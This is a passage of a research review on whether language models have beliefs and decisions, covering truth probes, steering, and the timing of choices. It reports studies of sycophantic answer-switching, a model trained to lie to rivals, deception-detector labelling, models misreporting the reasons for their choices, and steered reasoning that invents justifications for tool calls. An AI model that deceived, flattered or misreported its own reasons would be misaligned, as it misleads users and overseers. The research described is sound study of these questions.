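The search for a marker starts with statements that are plainly true or plainly false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They gave each sentence to a model and recorded the activation vector *h* at the final full stop, where the network can draw on the whole sentence. Then they trained a probe on 70 percent of these vectors. It computes

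$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

where *μ* is the average of the training vectors. Training adjusts *w* until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. Researchers call *w* a truth direction, because the further a vector lies that way, the more likely the probe makes it that the sentence is true. A simpler method is to subtract the average vector for false sentences from the average for true ones, as one would to compute a steering vector.

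The researchers then test the probe on the other 30 percent of the sentences. In most studies, they score the results by concordance, which they call AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

### Sentences with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes and reported high accuracy. Their statements included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes might, for instance, have learned to recognise things that belong together, like Paris and France, which also appear together in the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

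Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid using labels. They looked for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, with a penalty for assigning 0.5 to both. But inserting "not" reverses many properties besides truth, and this method also proved fragile.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found stronger evidence later in 2023. Using short, unambiguous sentences, they trained linear probes that often worked on subjects outside their training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks these results against a classifier that receives only the wording. After training on number comparisons, that classifier got 49 percent of statements about Spanish translations right, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes got 97 percent right in both the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, so they cannot have relied on the wording.

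Transfer was also poor from training sentences that said "larger than" to test sentences that said "smaller than". The wording-only classifier got every test sentence wrong, presumably because it had learned that true sentences tend to start with a big number. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7 percent right, so it may have learned something similar. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55 percent right.

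Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation for such reversals in 2024. In their account, truth occupies two directions. Along the general direction *g*, true sentences lie on one side whether or not they contain "not". Along the second direction *s*, negated sentences are the other way round. Measured from the average, a true affirmative sentence then lies at *g* + *s* and a true negated one at *g* − *s*. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences will point roughly along *g* + *s*, so its score for a true negated sentence is

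$$(g+s)\cdot(g-s) = |g|^2 - |s|^2$$

If *s* is longer than *g*, the score is negative and the probe classifies the true sentence as false. If *g* is longer, the probe classifies the sentence correctly. If they are equally long, the score is zero and doesn't indicate either label.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes as a sentence passes through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 percent. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about a third. By the middle layers the general direction was dominant, and the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.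 The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing, and a researcher who probes only one early layer could wrongly conclude that the model has no general marker.

### One marker or several

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that the negation failure may have had more to do with the model than with the probe. It found that truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to harder question sets.

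The number of steps needed to check a statement seems to be one reason probes fail on new kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues tried statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on counts over two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations held some of the information, but along a different direction. Sums with two or three operations were also much harder than sums with one.

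These failures may reflect a missing belief rather than a missing marker. The models had 2 to 9 billion weights and could not write out any steps before the researchers read their activations. A person who glanced at the list of cities might have no opinion about it either. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but Poulis and colleagues did not do this.

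*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) is more pessimistic. It trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred between sets of trivia questions but usually not to specialised subjects. Most pairs of probes pointed in near-orthogonal directions, which the paper defines as having a cosine similarity below 0.5. That means an angle of more than 60 degrees, so the directions can still overlap considerably.

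Angles can also mislead because two probes can differ greatly in dimensions along which the data don't vary and still classify every sentence alike. An activation vector in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but the data in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) varied along fewer than 100 dimensions. When the researchers weighted each dimension by how much the data varied along it, similarity between probes accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well they transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

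Ying and colleagues tested probes on statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds generally worked on the others. This is good evidence of a shared marker, though perhaps not of belief about the world. The statements counted as true include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which someone can accept without believing that Frodo existed. A direction that groups this with a statement about the boiling point of water seems to track what is correct in the relevant context.

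The same probes, trained on the five kinds of truth, failed on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched its answer. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, so a general direction exists even though training on a single kind of data doesn't find it. The probes failed less badly in base models, scoring 0.74 in two Llama models before post-training and 0.62 and 0.59 after it.

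Some of these "lies" may have been changes of mind, since an expert's opinion is evidence. Ying and colleagues always treat the first answer as the model's true belief, so their labels do not distinguish lies from changes of mind.

### The true answer and the expected answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why a low score on lies may not mean that the model has hidden or lost the truth. In the paper's game, a model reads in its prompt that a flag is set to 0 or 1. It should report the flag's value correctly to a user who introduces himself as an ally and incorrectly to one who introduces himself as a rival.

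In conversations with an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could have learned either. With a rival they are always opposite, so the probe's score for detecting the expected answer is 1 minus its score for detecting the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it answered falsely to every rival. At the last layer, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, which is the same as 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth, which shows that the activations still contained the true value.

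These second probes also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. Because the prompt stated the value, they may only have detected information copied from the prompt. The experiment undermines one inference from a low score, but it does not show that the model believed anything about the flag.

The flat-Earth conversation has the same structure as the game. A probe trained on honest answers could reverse when the role-play begins, because in honest answers the true shape and the shape the speaker is expected to give are the same. To track a belief through the role-play, a researcher would need training data in which the two differ. The researcher should also use the same probe throughout. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of 14 system prompts, the probes' scores on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single fixed probe scored at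 least 0.875 on all of them.

### Whether the marker affects the output

Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true. Editing the activations along the truth direction they had found changed the models' answers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along such directions, at the best layer and strength, switched the label in almost all cases for every model family tested except Qwen. But in these tasks the model's output is a judgement of truth, so a direction that merely favoured the word "true" over "false" would produce the same result.

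A belief should also affect what follows from it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 when New York has its shortest days, given the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. When they moved the activations for such premises towards "false", the probe gave conclusions that followed from the premises a lower probability, by up to about ten percentage points, and gave conclusions that contradicted them a higher one. Beliefs should interact this way, but the researchers measured the effect using the same direction inside the network that they had used to move the activations, not the model's answers.

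The same study found that an unrelated or scrambled premise typically moved a probe's reading about as much as a relevant one when the probe had been trained on sentences without premises. Training on sentences with premises reduced this serious flaw but did not remove it.

Truth directions have weaker effects when models answer open questions. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a plausible wrong one. Directions specific to one subject raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general direction could be useful for monitoring a model but not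 for controlling it.

Results from other studies differ on the size of the effect. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Qwen2-7B's results on 617 questions changed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes in opposite directions, while random directions had no significant effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found no comparable control over correctness. Pushes in either direction had similar effects and changed few answers, mostly the same borderline ones.

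A direction for refusing did work in those small models. The proposed explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but it needs a particular fact to answer correctly. This seems right, and it makes open questions a poor test of whether a model uses its marker. A stronger sense of truth wouldn't help a person name a book's author if they had no idea who wrote it. Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example is a better test, because the researcher changes the marker on one specific claim and checks whether the model's advice changes to match.

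### A posterior in the activations

A marker of truth gives at most one number per statement, but if a model's belief is a distribution over latent concepts, its activations should contain more than that. Adam Shai and colleagues tested this in 2024 on small transformers trained on sequences from processes they had designed. Each process moves between a few hidden states and produces a token at each step. The network receives only the tokens, but the researchers know the process and can use Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state.

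Suppose a process with two states produces a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and stays in its current state 90 percent of the time. An observer who starts by giving each state a probability of 0.5 and then sees a 1 should raise the probability of A to 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. Since the process may then switch states, the probability that it is in A at the next step is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68.

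With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one process that Shai and colleagues studied, the ideal observer's possible beliefs form a fractal inside this triangle, and a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. The activations also differed between beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Because training rewarded only next-token prediction, this is striking evidence that a network can learn to track a posterior, although the networks were small and trained only on data from such processes.

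Sarfati and colleagues looked for something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a model trained on ordinary text. They gave it a list such as "533,460,689,432", with each number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rounded. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the curve that produced the list. A hundred draws are too few to show the curve's shape clearly, so the researchers infer that the model has a prior favouring bell curves.

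As the source's mean went from 300 to 700 with its standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth, curved path. They traced another as the standard deviation went from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Mean and standard deviation thus act like coordinates on a curved surface. Probes could distinguish nine means, spaced 50 apart, with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less and less useful for higher pairs of means, as expected on a curved surface.

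In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers came from a source with mean 300 and the rest from one with mean 700. The model's predicted mean soon settled at the new value. Its predicted spread widened sharply, then took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations followed a path that matched these changes, from one region of the surface to the other.

A Bayesian who assumed a single, unchanging source would instead average all the numbers so far. After 300 numbers from the new source, its predicted mean would be (1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700)/1,300, or about 392, and its predicted standard deviation about 196. Over several switches, the model adapted faster to the later ones, which better fits a Bayesian who thinks that sources sometimes change and so discounts the old numbers.

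Straight-line steering distorts the prediction. Adding part of the vector from the average activations for mean 300 to those for mean 700 moved the predicted mean to the target of 500, but made the spread much too large. The straight line passes through activations that no such list of numbers produces. Steering along the bend instead moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100. If steering changes the prior, as in the latent-concept equation, a straight push here changes the prior over the mean and also disturbs the spread.

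The predicted spread differs from the model's uncertainty about the mean. After 1,000 draws, an ideal observer would know the mean to within a few units but still expect the next number to differ from it by about 100. The surface represents the model's prediction for the next number, but a full posterior would also represent the confidence in that prediction. The observers of two and forty coin tosses differed in this confidence.

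### Measuring the findings against the four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief-like state all come in degrees, and neither search has found a state that fully meets all four.

| Condition | Marker of truth | Posterior over a source of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Met for simple facts, weak for counting and multi-step sums | Met after about 100 numbers |
| Coherence | Copes with "not" from the middle layers on, but irrelevant context shifts it | Barely tested, since a network's output probabilities add up to 1 by construction |
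| Uniformity | Shared by five kinds of truth, but not by sycophantic lies unless they are in the training data | Similar surfaces in several models, but for one kind of task |
| Use | Strong effect on true-or-false verdicts, weak or disputed effect on other answers | Moving along the surface changes the prediction as intended |

Whether a marker counts as uniform depends partly on the tools researchers have. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a marker could sit in different layers for different sentences and still be uniform, if researchers had a theory of where to look for each sentence. Ying and colleagues' joint probe goes some way towards meeting this condition, but it has to be trained on each new kind of lie.

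### Common opinion and acceptance

A state could do well on all four conditions and still not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe tracking what experts widely believe might score just as well as one tracking truth. They also note that results in the Othello experiments differed greatly depending on whether researchers looked for "black" and "white" squares or for "mine" and "yours". The researcher's guess about which concepts the model uses therefore limits how well a probe can work.

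Researchers could partly solve this problem by collecting true statements that most people think are false, and testing whether the probe's outputs match the facts or popular opinion. Expert opinion is harder to separate from truth, because the researchers' own labels come from experts. It is also less clear that this difference matters, since people also get most of their beliefs about distant cities and chemical elements from authorities.

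Friedman and Duede's main objection is that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An engineer may design a bridge assuming that lorries will fill every lane. She doesn't believe that they will, and for a temporary footbridge she would assume a less extreme load. Her belief about the traffic depends on evidence and stays the same from one project to the next, while what she accepts depends on what is at stake.

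An accepted claim could meet the conditions of coherence, use and uniformity, because it can fit with other accepted claims, guide output and appear in many subjects. Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptance from belief, and that even designing suitable training data would be a research project. They conclude that researchers have to study behaviour across many situations, with internal tools in a supporting role.

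The experiment Friedman and Duede ask for may be more feasible than they suggest. Researchers could train one truth probe, leave it unchanged, and give a model the same evidence with different stakes. If the probe's reading stayed the same while the model's choices changed, that would suggest the probe measures belief. If the reading changed with the stakes, the probe would seem to measure something more like acceptance. Wang and colleagues have already done the behavioural half and found that models' stated confidence held steady as the stakes rose, as a belief should. But the full experiment would prove Friedman and Duede's broader point, because the probe's reading means little until someone varies the situation and observes what the model does.

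### What exactly the model believes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that to label a statement as a lie, a researcher must know what the model believes when it makes the statement, and that a prompt can change this belief. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When other prompts cast Gemini as a character, such as a secret-service agent guarding a bunker, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, a probe trained with "I am Qwen" labelled as a lie would have learned from a wrong label.

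Smith and colleagues also doubt that a belief always has one exact content, a point they make about agents in general. Suppose someone arrives at the office and realises that they left their keycard at home. We could describe them as believing that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Several of these descriptions may predict the person's behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

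Representationalists can accept the keycard case. A state may represent the card as being at home without specifying where in the home, just as a map of Europe shows Paris in France without showing any streets. Researchers can test how specific the state is by editing it. If the edit changes whether a model sends someone home for the card, but not which room it tells them to search, the state represents that the card is in the house but not which room it is in. An interpretationist who has only behaviour to go on must choose between descriptions that predict the same actions, while a representationalist can hope that evidence about the mechanism will support one description over the others.

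That hope depends on there being a mechanism to find. Smith and colleagues, who follow Dennett, describe a chess program that plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, often enough that an opponent can learn to expect them. The program may still contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one emerges separately from its search through possible moves. A language model's beliefs could likewise show up reliably in its behaviour without any single internal pattern behind them. Dennett's followers would still call them beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no internal state came close to meeting their conditions, attributing beliefs to the model would be much less useful. Existing probes do not settle which description fits, since a failed search may only mean that the researchers tested the wrong direction.

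## What counts as a decision, and when it is made

A decision happens at a particular time and settles what to do, whereas a belief can last for years without anyone acting on it. To find out when a language model decides, a researcher first has to say which event in producing an answer counts as the decision. There are at least four candidates, and the choice among them can change when the model is said to have decided.

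### Probabilities, tokens, answers and actions

Suppose an agent has to say whether to delete an old backup, and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 70 percent and "No" 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, the agent says yes in about 70 of 100 runs. At temperature *T*, the probability of "Yes" is

$$P_T(\text{Yes}) = \frac{0.7^{1/T}}{0.7^{1/T} + 0.3^{1/T}}$$

If the agent has a 70 percent chance of saying yes to a deletion at a temperature of 1, and otherwise says no, its chance of saying yes at a temperature of 0.5 is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent. At a temperature of 2 it is 60 percent, and under greedy decoding the agent always says yes. By lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the operator gets about 14 more deletions per 100 runs without changing the weights or the prompt.

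If the decision is the pair of probabilities the network computed, all these runs contain the same decision, even those in which the agent keeps the backup. If it is the sampled token, the runs contain different decisions, but only because of a random number generated outside the network. The token can also differ from the final answer, since a model might write "Yes, it is old enough, but there is no other copy, so no." The final answer can differ from the executed action, for instance if the program asks the backup's owner for permission and the owner refuses.

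Which of these is best depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know what training did to a model should compare the computed probabilities, because the operator's settings do not affect them. Predicting how many backups an agent will delete requires counting its actions under the temperature and permission checks it will have in use. If an evaluator counts answers from one model at a temperature of 0.5 and from another at 1, the first could appear more willing to delete things even when the two networks are identical.

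Written reasoning makes this harder. Suppose that 70 of 100 reasoning texts end in favour of deletion, and after each text the network is almost certain of the matching answer. Lowering the temperature only for the last token would then change almost nothing. Lowering it from the start would change which reasoning texts the model writes, and the formula cannot predict how that would affect the answer.

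### Intention and commitment

A person settles what to do by forming an intention, but none of the four candidates has to settle anything in this way. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque define intention as "choice with commitment", according to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Their account builds on Michael Bratman's.

Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has to work out how to get to the station. She turns down a meeting at half past nine because the intention rules out plans that conflict with it. She keeps track of whether she is on time. She doesn't have to intend every side effect she expects, such as making the carriage more crowded. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) adds that an intention stores the result of deliberation, which lets people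 coordinate with their future selves. If she reconsidered whether to take the train every few minutes, she could not plan anything around it.

The philosopher Iwan Williams asked whether anything inside a language model works like this. Friedman and Duede report that he looked for five features of intentions: they have the function of making the world match their content, can concern the distant future, can be abstract enough to satisfy in several ways, involve commitment, and fit into a system of plans. He considered two kinds of internal representation. One carries a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. The other promotes particular output words, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse that the model has not yet written.

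Both kinds of representation fit the criteria of abstraction and function well, and there was evidence of influence at least ten tokens ahead. Commitment was more doubtful. A model that was going to use "hat" as its rhyme also wrote text that suited "cat", so the rejected word still influenced the line. Williams concluded that if these representations are intentions, they differ from human ones.

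Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and let it shape how they carry out Plan A. A traveller may book a hotel with free cancellation, for example, in case they can't go. This is a fair point about people, but the couplet alone doesn't show whether "cat" was a fallback or only the second most probable word. A fallback should take over when the first plan fails, whereas a close second should take over as soon as something makes it slightly more probable.

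### A stable rule for choosing

Researchers can also study decisions without looking for an inner commitment. The AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward defines the intention behind an act by the agent's reasons for choosing it, and uses this definition to infer intentions from the behaviour of language models. If a model weighs the same considerations in the same way each time, "decision" can refer to the option it selects by weighing them.

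Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked for such a rule in choices between two options with four attributes each. One theme was drugs, described by their efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the other two were public policies and software. Each attribute was low, medium or high, and each option was better on at least one, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to pick an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

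For each model and theme, they fitted a rule to the choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(A) = \beta_0 + \sum_{f} \beta_f\, d_f$$

Here *d_f* is the number of levels by which option A is better than option B on attribute *f*, *β_f* is the weight of that attribute, and *β*₀ is any leaning towards whichever option is labelled A. Suppose that *β*₀ is 0, efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and otherwise equal, the log odds are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model should choose A 62 percent of the time. If A is instead two levels worse on safety, the log odds are 2 − 3 = −1, and the figure falls to 27 percent. The rule can also be used to identify which attribute contributed most to the predicted choice, which is efficacy in the first case and safety in the second.

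Across four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, the rule matched 80.4 percent of the choices on new problems. A rule that weighted every attribute equally did clearly worse. The errors are partly due to the models' inconsistency. When the researchers repeated a problem with the options relabelled or the attributes reordered, two responses agreed only 73 percent of the time. At that rate, a rule based only on the attributes could be right at most about 86 percent of the time, even by always predicting the more common choice. The fitted rule therefore captures most of the regularity in these choices.

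The models were much worse at naming the attribute that most influenced their choices. They named the one with the largest inferred contribution in only 61.0 percent of cases. Some of this disagreement comes from the method. When the rule predicts the wrong option, its main attribute favours that option, while the model usually names one that favours its own choice. Disagreement was also more common when the trade-off was close. After Freedman and Toni corrected for the model's actual choice, the named and inferred attributes differed in 42 percent of the closest cases but only 11 percent of the clearest.

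When the inferred attribute differed from the one the model named, the inferred one usually mattered more to the choice. In 314 such cases, removing the information about the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the named attribute. Still, the models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the label's border, the models almost never called border thickness decisive.

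A model can have a fairly stable way of choosing and still misreport it, as people often do. Saying that a model "decided on the basis of safety" is a claim about how its choice varies with safety, and the model's own explanation is only one piece of evidence for that claim.

### Deciding what to find out

Freedman and Toni gave the models all the information at once, but an agent often has to decide what to find out before it can decide what to do. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these two decisions with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then has to say which button is biased. Only this final answer counts towards success.

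Each button starts with a 25 percent probability of being biased. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability that A is biased rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5 percent. If the player sees green, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 3 × 0.5), or about 6 percent. The best strategy is to choose the available button that is most likely to be biased in every round, including the last. This strategy succeeds in 67.8 percent of games.

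Because the researchers knew the correct probabilities in every round, they could trace lost games to two sources. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence a player had collected. The sampling loss is the difference between this rate and 67.8 percent, and it comes from pressing uninformative buttons. The inference loss is the difference between this rate and the player's actual success rate, and it comes from drawing the wrong conclusion.

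The 46 people who completed the experiment succeeded about 61 percent of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, while models with extended reasoning lost 5.1 and 2.9. Across eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, the additional reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. The amount of text doesn't explain this difference, since one model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more when choosing what to press than when giving its final answer.

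The same rule would have been best for both kinds of choice, but the models followed it much more closely in the final choice. So a rule that describes how a model makes one kind of decision may not describe how it makes another, even within the same game.

Guiomar and colleagues also estimated how sharply players turned their beliefs into a final choice. Leaving out forgetting and any fondness for particular buttons, their equation for the probability of choosing button *k* is

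$$\Pr(\text{choose } k) = \frac{p_k^{\,\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\kappa}}$$

where *p_k* is the probability that the button is biased. If *κ* is 0, the player ignores the evidence. If it is 1, a player who thinks a button 70 percent likely chooses it 70 percent of the time. As *κ* grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the most likely button.

This is the temperature formula with *κ* in place of 1/*T*. If only two buttons are still possible, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a *κ* of 2 gives the likelier one an 84 percent chance of being chosen, as a temperature of 0.5 did for the backup. The operator sets the temperature, but the researchers infer *κ* from behaviour. Extended reasoning usually raised *κ*, and differences in *κ* accounted for 63 percent of the variation in inference loss between models. Part of what looks like indecision may still be poor calculation, because the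 equation starts from the correct probabilities. A model that miscalculated them and then firmly chose the wrong button could also receive a low *κ*.

### Choices that are predictable before the reasoning

A rule for choosing does not specify when a particular choice is made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a reasoning model's choice is often in place before the first word of its reasoning. This evidence goes against the natural view that the model decides at the end of its chain of thought, after considering the options.

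One study defined the decision as whether the model called a tool. The researchers gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, in which a suitable tool was sometimes missing. They trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had concordance scores above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dipped early in the reasoning and rose again towards its end. In more than 80 percent of cases, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end, which almost always matched what the model did.

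The researchers then computed a steering vector for tool calls from the model's activations before the reasoning began. They added it to induce tool calls and subtracted it to suppress them, using 100 new examples for each test. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's choice.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
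| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(A second count in the paper gives 45 percent for the first figure.) A true/false direction taken from a set of logic problems reversed no choices. The effect therefore depended on the direction used, not just on disturbing the network.

When steering reversed a choice, the written reasoning often justified the new one. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. Two other language models judged such changes and agreed on 58 of the 62 When2Call cases in which steering induced a tool call from Qwen. In 53 of the 58, they found that the reasoning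 contained invented facts, settings or user wishes, and in the other five that it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering suppressed tool calls, the steered models more often hesitated at length.

This is good evidence that the direction affects tool calls, but weaker evidence that the model had decided before it began to reason. The researchers computed the vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept applying it while the model wrote, so the steering could have worked by changing the reasoning. Qwen's results without reasoning also suggest this. In that mode, the strongest steering reversed only 18 to 29 percent of choices, fewer than with reasoning in every comparison. If the reasoning only restated a decision already made, removing it should not have made the choice harder to change. The invented justifications show what a model writes under constant steering,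 which may differ from what it writes without steering.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no probes. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, they cut the text off, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model give a provisional answer. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32 percent of cases, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after its last change. The share of questions on which the provisional answer never changed varied widely between tasks, as the next table shows.

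| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 87% |
| Multiple-choice question | 59% | 56% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 75% |
| Mathematics problem with a numeric answer | 19% | 10% |

The models nearly always chose the same tool without reasoning as with their full reasoning, but they usually needed the reasoning to reach their final answers in mathematics. Esakkiraja and colleagues thus studied the kind of choice on which reasoning makes the least difference. Matching a request for a song to a list of tools takes little reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the choice is predictable from the start.

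A provisional answer is also what the model would say if someone stopped it, but the model has not necessarily decided on it. A juror may lean towards acquittal in a first vote and vote for it again after three days of discussion. The first vote predicts the last, but the discussion could have changed the juror's mind, and nobody could tell on the first day that it would not. Likewise, Datta and colleagues could identify the last change of answer only after the model had finished. They trained a probe to recognise when the answer had stabilised. Using it saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by up to 2 percent, so much of the later text contributed little to these answers.

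### A choice that forms late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found a case where a model's choice seems to form near the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right if, for instance, the group had accepted a wrong deadline. Mendi and Bent counted the model's final token, chosen from two symbols, as its decision.

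The researchers compared their probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation, because the words alone may make one choice more likely. The text-only classifier scored 0.631 for concordance. A probe on the activations just before the reasoning scored 0.664, a difference within the margin of error. The probes' scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at its end.

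The result was very different for a model that answered directly. At the same position in the prompt, a probe scored 0.997, against 0.621 for the text alone. The next token in this model is the decision, so the network must already have computed it, and the score shows that the method can detect a choice at that position when one exists. However, this appears to be a version of the model that the researchers fine-tuned to give its decision at once, so the comparison changes the training as well as the reasoning.

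Before the reasoning began, a probe on the reasoning model's activations could identify which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition, with 51 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 34 percent. The model seems to have first represented what kind of contribution was missing and later computed whether to speak.

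The content of the reasoning also had a modest influence on the choice. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, 27.7 percent of the decisions changed. When they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3 percent changed. Much of the effect of cutting therefore came from disrupting the usual format, but the first half of the real reasoning kept some decisions from changing.

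The early probe result comes from short, reconstructed extracts and 196 examples. On complete conversations, the activations before the reasoning gave modest information about the choice beyond what the text provided, although the choice was still much easier to read after the reasoning. The study therefore shows that a high early score needs a text-only comparison, but not that reasoning models always decide late. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues lack this comparison, so some of their probes' success may come from detecting whether the prompt contained a suitable tool.

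### Why a predictable choice is not yet a decision

A teacher who gives a reliable pupil the problem 17 × 24 can predict that she will write 408. The answer is already fixed, but she has not worked it out yet. A crude probe that checks only whether either number is even would correctly predict that her answer will be even. In the same way, a probe can predict a model's choice from features of the prompt that will lead to that choice, before the model has computed it.

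Repeated runs on the same prompt can show whether the outcome was settled before the model began reasoning. The activations just before the first reasoning token are in principle the same in every run. If 70 of 100 runs end with the agent deleting the backup and 30 with it keeping the backup, those activations fixed only the odds, and random draws during the reasoning determined the outcome of each run. If all 100 runs end in deletion, the outcome was settled in advance, though possibly in the same way as the pupil's answer.

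To show that the model had already decided, researchers would need to find a state before the reasoning that predicts the choice better than the text does, then alter it only at that moment. If the choice changed even though they left the network alone afterwards, the early state would have had its own effect. That effect might not last. When Li and colleagues briefly steered models that were predicting coin tosses, later tosses removed most of the effect in the smaller models.

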